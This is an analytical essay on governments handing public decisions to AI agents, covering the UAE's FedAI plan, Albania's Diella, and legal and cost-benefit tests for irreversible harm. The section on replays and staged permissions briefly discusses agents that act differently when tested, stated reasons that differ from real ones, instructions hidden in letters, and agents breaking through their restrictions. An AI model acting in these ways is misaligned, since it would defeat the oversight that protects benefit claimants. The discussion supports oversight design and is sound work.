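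On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that from March 2027 the public will be able to access government services through ordinary conversation with an agent called Mira. Two days later, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported that the platform's first partners had joined. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Faisal. A shared platform could make it easier to audit every agent in the same way, but a fault in it could affect many ministries at once.

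It is much less clear which tasks and decisions will stay with people. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that officials held a workshop in August under the principle "human leads, AI enables" and discussed ways to classify tasks. The work covers policy-making as well as routine services. The government does not appear to have published its classification, a list of decisions reserved for officials, or any impact assessment. Faisal describes a control centre that AI systems and people will continuously audit, but these audits would mainly find faults in agents already at work.

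The targets are also hard to interpret. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an information chief at a finance company, says 50% is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. By that definition, a ministry could reach the target with software that drafts letters for officers to sign, or by letting agents refuse residence permits, which would hand over far more power.

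The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%. If officials now get 60 of every 100 decisions right, accuracy can't rise by 90%, because that would mean 114 right decisions out of 100. The government may mean 90% fewer mistakes, which would reduce the 40 wrong decisions to 4. Nobody can check whether the government has met this target without a published baseline.

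In a commentary on the April announcement, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of decisions hides the cause, and that people have to prove the machine wrong. Their evidence comes from scandals such as Robodebt, where the software made one kind of decision, so this evidence can't show how often agents will fail. Their criticism of the incentives is stronger. A minister whose assessment depends on speed has a reason not to look for problems that would delay the launch.

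Ministers may resist that pressure, and the UAE has years of experience with digital services. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that the government should decide in advance which decisions need human review. He also wants it to keep auditing models after launch, particularly for bias, because the population speaks many languages. The UAE could adopt both proposals under its current plan, and publishing the results would help outsiders see whether the phases depend on evidence or follow a fixed schedule.

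### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously a chatbot on the government's online services portal, as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) described Diella's job as overseeing all public procurement contracts. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award them. Rama promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption.

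The claim has shrunk considerably since then. *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (El País, February 2026) quotes Rama as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, which would process data and give quick answers. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told its journalists that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished the technical specifications, according to *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (ABC Color, 2026).

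In November 2026 Rama presented a new, centralised model for state purchasing. Technology would support every stage, but people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. Diella would collect companies' details from more than 40 public registers and supervise the writing of specifications and the evaluation of bids. But Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the electronic system. The agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's goal of bringing AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, probably 2027.

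Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on particular procurement processes. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that, contrary to what the government had first said, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually. This improves on the original idea because a losing bidder could examine the file instead of having to trust the machine. For now Diella mainly helps citizens use online services, with about 20,000 interactions a day according to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. There is still no record of tenders that could show whether Diella reduces corruption.

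Prosecutors have accused the heads of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. The director and her deputy were charged but not indicted as of August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* reports that the investigation continued in November and also covered suspected coercion and money laundering. The High Court had replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month, and she could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

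Even if every allegation in this case proved false, a test of the software could miss tenders that were rigged before any bids arrived. Officials can rig a tender by writing a specification that only one company can meet, and an incorruptible program would then correctly award that company the contract. Before launch, assessors should give Diella old tenders that courts have found to be rigged, mixed with honest ones, to see whether it detects restrictive specifications. They also need to find out who can change its criteria and whether anyone outside AKSHI would know. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to settle who is responsible for any decisions Diella makes, because the government never named a person.

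Albania has figures that could form part of a baseline. Rama said that 23% of its contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If that share falls after the new system starts, competition may have improved, or colluding companies may have learned to submit a second, losing bid. Auditors would still have to examine individual tenders to find out which.

### Replays, logs and staged permissions

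Supporters of agents can reply that officials are much harder to test. The council can give an agent the same claim 1,000 times and change only the tenant's nationality, whereas an officer would soon notice the repetition. The council can also record every query the agent makes, letter it sends and payment it stops. Good logs would preserve much of the causal trail that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say is effectively lost by the time harm becomes visible. The Polish job-centre clerks who quietly worked around their computer left no comparable record. A log does not establish why the agent acted, though, since a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

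Passing many replays also doesn't rule out a large number of failures after launch. If an agent never exceeds its authority in 30,000 independent replays, testers can be 95% confident that it would exceed it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar cases. The National reports that UAE government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year. If agents handled half of them, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 15,400 failures a year. The 95% confidence holds only if the replays resemble real cases and the agent behaves the same way in both.

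The council could make tests harder for the agent to recognise by mixing test claims with live ones after launch, much as it would plant errors to test its officers. If the agent can't tell them apart, its behaviour on the test claims is good evidence of its behaviour on the live ones. An agent that behaves well only in tests would then have to behave well on every claim to pass. But the test claims would need realistic records in every system the agent can query, and someone would have to stop them from triggering real payments.

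Even so, some faults will get through, so the council also needs to limit what an untested fault can do. With staged permissions, an agent starts with very little authority and receives more only after its conduct at the previous stage has justified it. Shadow runs and pilots limit how many people an agent can affect, while staged permissions limit what it can do to any of them. For housing benefit, the stages might look like this:

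| What the agent may do | Limit enforced by other software | Evidence needed for more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read records and draft letters | It cannot send or change anything | Officers find its drafts at least as accurate as their own |
| Ask employers and landlords for information | It can write only to people named in the file | Few misleading letters, and no private details sent to the wrong person |
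| Release delayed payments | £500 each and 20 a day | Random rechecks find no more wrong payments than officers made |
| Delay a payment | Two days, after which the money goes out unless an officer confirms the delay | Independent checks show that most delays were justified and tenants could cope with them |

At the third stage, the agent could wrongly release at most £10,000 a day, even if every test before launch had been misleading. The council can calculate this limit without knowing how the model works or whether it recognises a test. The payment system itself has to refuse to release more than £500. Telling the agent not to exceed that amount would provide much less protection, because the agent might misread the instruction or follow a different one hidden in a letter.

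The limits must also cover combinations of permissions. Reading tax records and writing to landlords may each seem harmless, but together they let the agent tell a landlord what his tenant earns. The council should also return the agent to an earlier stage when the supplier changes the model, at least until the new version passes the same checks. Monthly updates would make this a nuisance and give the council a reason to keep an older model it understands.

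Staged permissions can't guarantee that an agent will behave well with more authority, because each stage tests the agent only with the powers it has at that point. They may also fail if the agent can break through its restrictions, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, so staff need to watch for attempts to do so and be able to cut off its access quickly. The UAE plans to introduce agents ministry by ministry and service by service. It could also stage their authority within each service, but ministers would need permission to fall behind schedule when an agent wasn't ready for the next stage.

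## Weighing benefits against harms that are hard to undo

Suppose the council has finished testing its housing benefit screen. Compared with the officers' own choices, the screen would find 72 more faulty applications a year but delay 108 more tenants who had done nothing wrong. It would save £60,000 a year, but one of the delayed tenants would probably lose her home. More testing could make these figures more precise, but somebody would still have to decide whether the savings justify the harm.

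Governments and courts have four common ways of deciding: cost-benefit analysis, the American due-process test, proportionality under human rights law, and precaution. They can lead to different answers on the same facts, partly because they treat irreversible harm differently.

### Adding up costs and benefits

In a cost-benefit analysis, the council puts a money value on every effect and goes ahead if the total is positive. Suppose the delay costs 107 of the tenants £50 each in bank charges and interest, and the council values the eviction at £16,250. The losses come to £21,600, so the screen produces a net gain of £38,400 a year.

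The method usefully counts small gains spread over many taxpayers, who seldom attend council meetings, and it can include the harm that officers already do. But the total doesn't show who bears the loss. An average cost of £200 per delayed tenant matches none of their losses, since 107 of them lost £50 each and the other lost her home. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks defended such totals by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The council could compensate the losers, but the method doesn't require it to.

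Analysts can partly correct for this by giving more weight to poor people's losses. If each pound a tenant loses counts as £2.50, the losses rise to £54,000 and the screen is still worth having. If it counts as £3, they rise to £64,800 and the council should reject the screen. Testing cannot determine the right weight, so the council should publish the totals under several weights and let its elected members choose.

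### The American due-process test

George Eldridge, an American worker with chronic anxiety and a back injury, began receiving disability benefits in 1968. Four years later, the agency monitoring his condition used a questionnaire and medical reports to decide that he was no longer disabled. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped. The Supreme Court had already given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

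Writing for the majority, Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, listed three factors that judges should weigh:

- the person's interest in what the government would take away;
- the risk that the existing procedure would take it away wrongly, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

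Eldridge lost his claim to a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. He would receive all the missed payments if he later proved he was eligible, so Justice Powell considered only his interest in having an income while he waited. The wait could exceed a year and cause significant hardship, but Powell thought the hardship was likely to be less than for someone losing welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Decisions also relied mostly on medical reports, so he thought an earlier hearing would add little. If payments continued until a hearing, most people would ask for one, and Powell warned that the expense might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

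Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure, and back pay would not have returned it. He added that, after creditors took their furniture, the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

The test helps the council focus on what one more safeguard would achieve. Suppose an officer phoned every tenant the screen flagged before holding the payment, and this cleared 60 of the 97 wrong flags each month. At 20 minutes each, the 115 calls would take about 38 hours, roughly one officer's working week, and would spare 60 households three weeks without money. A safeguard that took the same time but cleared only two flags would be much harder to justify.

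Judges also need a reliable error rate, and Eldridge's case shows how much estimates can differ. Among people who appealed as far as a hearing, 58.6% of decisions were reversed, while the government's overall figure was 3.3%. The lower figure left out mistakes that the agency corrected at an earlier stage of appeal. It also counted every unappealed decision as correct, including any against people too ill to appeal. Powell considered reversal rates relevant but not decisive. A council can estimate its error rate without relying on appeals by rechecking a random sample of files.

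Powell also wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This is risky advice for software such as the screen, whose wrong flags fall mainly on tenants with irregular wages. Those tenants may depend on a safeguard that seems unnecessary for most others. He gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair, but officials who can't explain how their program works have a weaker claim to that trust.

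### Proportionality and the SyRI judgment

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life. A government may interfere with that right only if doing so has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must strike a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion, and the government should not use a more intrusive method than it needs.

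Dutch campaign groups used this article to challenge SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked government records to find people worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal information that fell outside them. SyRI gave points for each sign of risk and reported people whose total passed a cutoff. The government could keep a report for two years without telling the person.

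The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody contested these figures. The campaigners argued that SyRI projects had not worked, but the court held that the government didn't have to prove beforehand that the system was effective. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* called the court's acceptance of the social need somewhat disappointing.

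SyRI failed on the fair balance, for several reasons taken together:

- **Secrecy.** The government would not disclose the signs of risk or how SyRI combined them, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check the claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and people had little means of defending themselves against a report.
- **Possible discrimination.** Officials had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. It might have linked risk to poverty or an immigration background, and nobody outside could see whether the safeguards prevented this.
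- **No independent review beforehand.** Each participating body judged for itself whether its data were necessary. The group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with their own interest in catching fraud. The government had not done a separate privacy assessment for each project, although the court knew of only five under the SyRI law.

The judges did not need to know how many people SyRI had wrongly reported, so their reasoning is useful before a launch, when that number is not yet available. It is already possible then to check whether an independent reviewer has examined the model. The council could meet much of the judges' standard by publishing what its screen looks for, telling tenants when it flags them and having an outsider review it before launch. The council should also find out whether a clearer application form would prevent many of the faults.

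The judgment is less helpful for deciding whether a system is worth having. Because the court did not require evidence of effectiveness, an open system that catches almost nobody might pass more easily than a secret one that works well. There is also no unit for measuring a fair balance, so another court could have weighed the same facts differently. The ruling left the government some options, because the court removed the legal force of the SyRI provisions but not of the broader law on sharing data, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves.

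### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Under a precautionary rule, doubts about serious or irreversible harm count against launching, and the sponsors have to show the system is safe enough. The council would not use its screen until it had good evidence that the delays would not cause tenants to lose their homes. The rule is most attractive when nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, because a cost-benefit analysis would then rest on a guess. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add that rules for AI often arrive only after design choices have had effects that are hard to undo.

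The main objection to waiting is that people have to live with the existing process in the meantime. Critics of American drug regulation have similarly argued, since Congress tightened the rules in 1962, that a "drug lag" kept useful medicines from patients. If 20 of the 72 additional faults that the screen finds each year were underpayments to tenants, a year's delay would leave those 20 tenants underpaid. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has identified a problem, which is another reason not to assume that the human process is the safe choice.

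The human process also does some irreversible harm. A man whom a judge needlessly jails before trial can't get those weeks back and may lose his job. Precaution doesn't clearly favor keeping or replacing the judge when either could do lasting harm. If a city required the same proof of safety for its existing process as for an AI system, it might have to stop using that process too.

Supporters of precaution can answer that the existing harms are better understood and that a faulty program can affect every file at once. An authority can also improve the human process while it waits, for example by giving officers more time. But this only helps if the authority uses the delay to make improvements, and Amsterdam went back to its old process after stopping Smart Check. A precautionary rule is easier to defend if it states what evidence would end the delay and who must collect it.

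### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave economists a way to value waiting, using the example of developing a natural area that nobody could later restore. The OECD describes this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

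Suppose a government is considering a permanent handover. There is a probability of 0.8 that the system is good and gains 100, and a probability of 0.2 that it is bad and loses 300. The units could be millions of pounds, and keeping the existing process is worth 0. The expected value of launching immediately is:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

The government could instead run a pilot, which would reduce the expected value by 10, including the benefits lost by waiting. If the pilot detects every bad system, the government launches only good ones, and the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If it detects half of the bad systems, the government launches a bad one with a probability of 0.1, and the expected value is 80 − 30 − 10 = 40.

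More generally, if the pilot detects a share *d* of bad systems, its value is:

80 − 60(1 − *d*) − 10 = 10 + 60*d*

This is more than 20 whenever *d* is greater than one sixth. A pilot that misses most bad systems can still be worth running, because each one it catches avoids such a large loss. Refusing the system forever is worth 0, which is less than launching it immediately. That ranking would reverse if the chance of a bad system were 30% instead of 20%, because an immediate launch would then have an expected value of −20. Few sponsors could tell whether the chance was 20% or 30%.

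The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The pilot does no lasting harm.** This matters most. If families lose their homes during the pilot, their loss must come off its value. With *d* at one half, the pilot is better than an immediate launch only if that loss is below 20.
- **The pilot never rejects a good system.** Suppose it detects half of the bad systems but also rejects a quarter of the good ones. The lost benefits reduce its value from 40 to 20, so it is no better than launching immediately.
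- **The government acts on the result.** If the pilot detects half of the bad systems but ministers cancel only one in three of those, it stops just one sixth of them. The government then gains nothing from having run it.
- **The information comes from the pilot.** Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A council waiting for a neighbouring council's results is in that position. If nobody else is using the system, waiting may teach the council very little, and it has to try the system on a small scale to learn.

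The expected value also has the weakness of any cost-benefit total, since it gives no indication of who would bear the loss of 300.

### How governments have withdrawn systems

The permanent handover in the example is an extreme case. Governments do withdraw systems. Reversibility depends on how fully, how quickly and at what cost they can undo both the handover and its effects.

In 2020, England withdrew a grading algorithm four days after students received their results. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted the grades they thought their pupils would have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used the algorithm to adjust these grades, partly to fit each school's past results. A-level students, who need their grades to enter university, received them on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, according to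 Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

Some of the trouble was foreseeable. Three days before the results, *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from the higher education think tank HEPI, criticised the narrow grounds for appeal and argued that students should be able to challenge an unfair grade. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them. On 17 August its chair announced that the teachers' grades would stand (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). The education secretary said there was more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve (Williamson, *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*).

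Other systems lasted much longer:

| System | Time in use | What the people affected could see | What officials could go back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam algorithm | 4 days after the results | A grade, which everyone received on the same day | Grades that teachers had already submitted |
| Michigan's MiDAS | About 2 years | A fraud notice | Investigation by staff |
| Robodebt | About 4 years | A debt letter | Checking payslips |
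| SyRI | About 6 years under its own law | Often nothing | Checks using fewer records |

Visibility probably made a large difference. Students could compare their grades with their classmates' the same morning, and newspapers could report the whole pattern by evening. But a person who received a Robodebt letter might think she alone had made a mistake, and someone named in a SyRI report might never learn of it.

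Students were also easy to organise. They already had the support of classmates, parents and schools, and universities were about to allocate places. The people in SyRI's records had to rely on campaign groups and a trade union, whose case took almost two years. Of the 61 cancelled or paused systems in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), 31 had already been in use. Government reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of those 31 cancellations, and 17 involved investigative or critical media coverage. The study covers only systems that somebody stopped, so it can't show how many harmful ones are still running.

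Finally, the English government had a working alternative. It already held the teachers' grades, so it didn't have to mark anything again. Students kept the algorithm's grade if it was higher, as UKAuthority's *Algorithms bypassed for exam marking in England, Wales and NI* reports, so no student had a reason to oppose the change. The alternative still had drawbacks. *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand* (Lough, 2020) reports that Williamson had earlier said using teachers' assessments "degrades every single exam result", and that universities suddenly had more successful applicants than they expected.

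Having an alternative isn't enough by itself to get a system stopped quickly. The Australian government could have returned to checking payslips at any time, but it would have given up the expected savings. These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but they suggest that a government should not count on public anger to stop a benefits system quickly, because claimants usually lack the students' advantages.

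Switching a system off may also leave much of its harm in place. Some people MiDAS wrongly accused waited almost nine years for compensation.

### Preserving a way back

A council can prepare for withdrawal while it is still negotiating the launch. It needs four things in particular.

**Retained staff.** If the council starts with ten trained officers, loses 15% each year and replaces none, about five will remain after four years. The council could keep officers in practice by having them decide a random 5% of applications without the screen, or about five files a month for each of the original ten. Those decisions would also provide a continuing comparison with the baseline. The council can't count on borrowing officers from other public bodies, which may have cut their own staff.

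The council should have a manual process, but trained officers can't do much if the only forms, records and letters are inside the supplier's software. The council should keep copies it can use without the supplier and rehearse a week of work without the system. The rehearsal should include making payments, because a correct decision doesn't help a tenant until the money reaches her.

Without an expiry date, opponents of the screen have to persuade the council to stop it. If permission ends after two years unless councillors renew it, supporters have to make their case again. Councillors may renew it without much thought, so the council should have to publish the screen's error rates and successful appeals before the vote. An expiry date is dangerous without a manual process, because councillors are unlikely to let the screen lapse if payments would stop with it.

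**Contract exit terms.** Suppose the screen costs £200,000 a year under a five-year contract that the council must pay in full whatever happens. Stopping after one year would mean paying £800,000 for software the council no longer uses, as well as paying the officers who replace it. A right to leave for £100,000 would make it much easier to admit a mistake. The contract should also give the council its data and decision logs in a usable format, and require the supplier to help during the changeover.

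These measures cost money, and we can use the earlier calculation to estimate what they may be worth. Suppose being able to reverse the launch cuts the loss from a bad system from 300 to 100. The value of launching immediately then rises from 20 to 60, so the government could justify spending up to 40 on that ability. A pilot costing 10 would be worthwhile only if it detected more than half of the bad systems, compared with more than a sixth if the launch couldn't be reversed.

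None of the four measures gives an evicted tenant her home back, but the council can often prevent that harm by continuing to pay people while it checks their applications. Suppose 12 of the 18 faulty applications the screen finds each month would lead to an overpayment averaging £60 a week. Over a three-week check, the council would overpay £2,160 a month, or about £26,000 a year. Powell doubted that governments recover much of what they overpay, so the council should assume the money is lost. It would still keep more than half of the £60,000 it hoped to save, and no honest tenant would miss her rent because an officer was checking her file.
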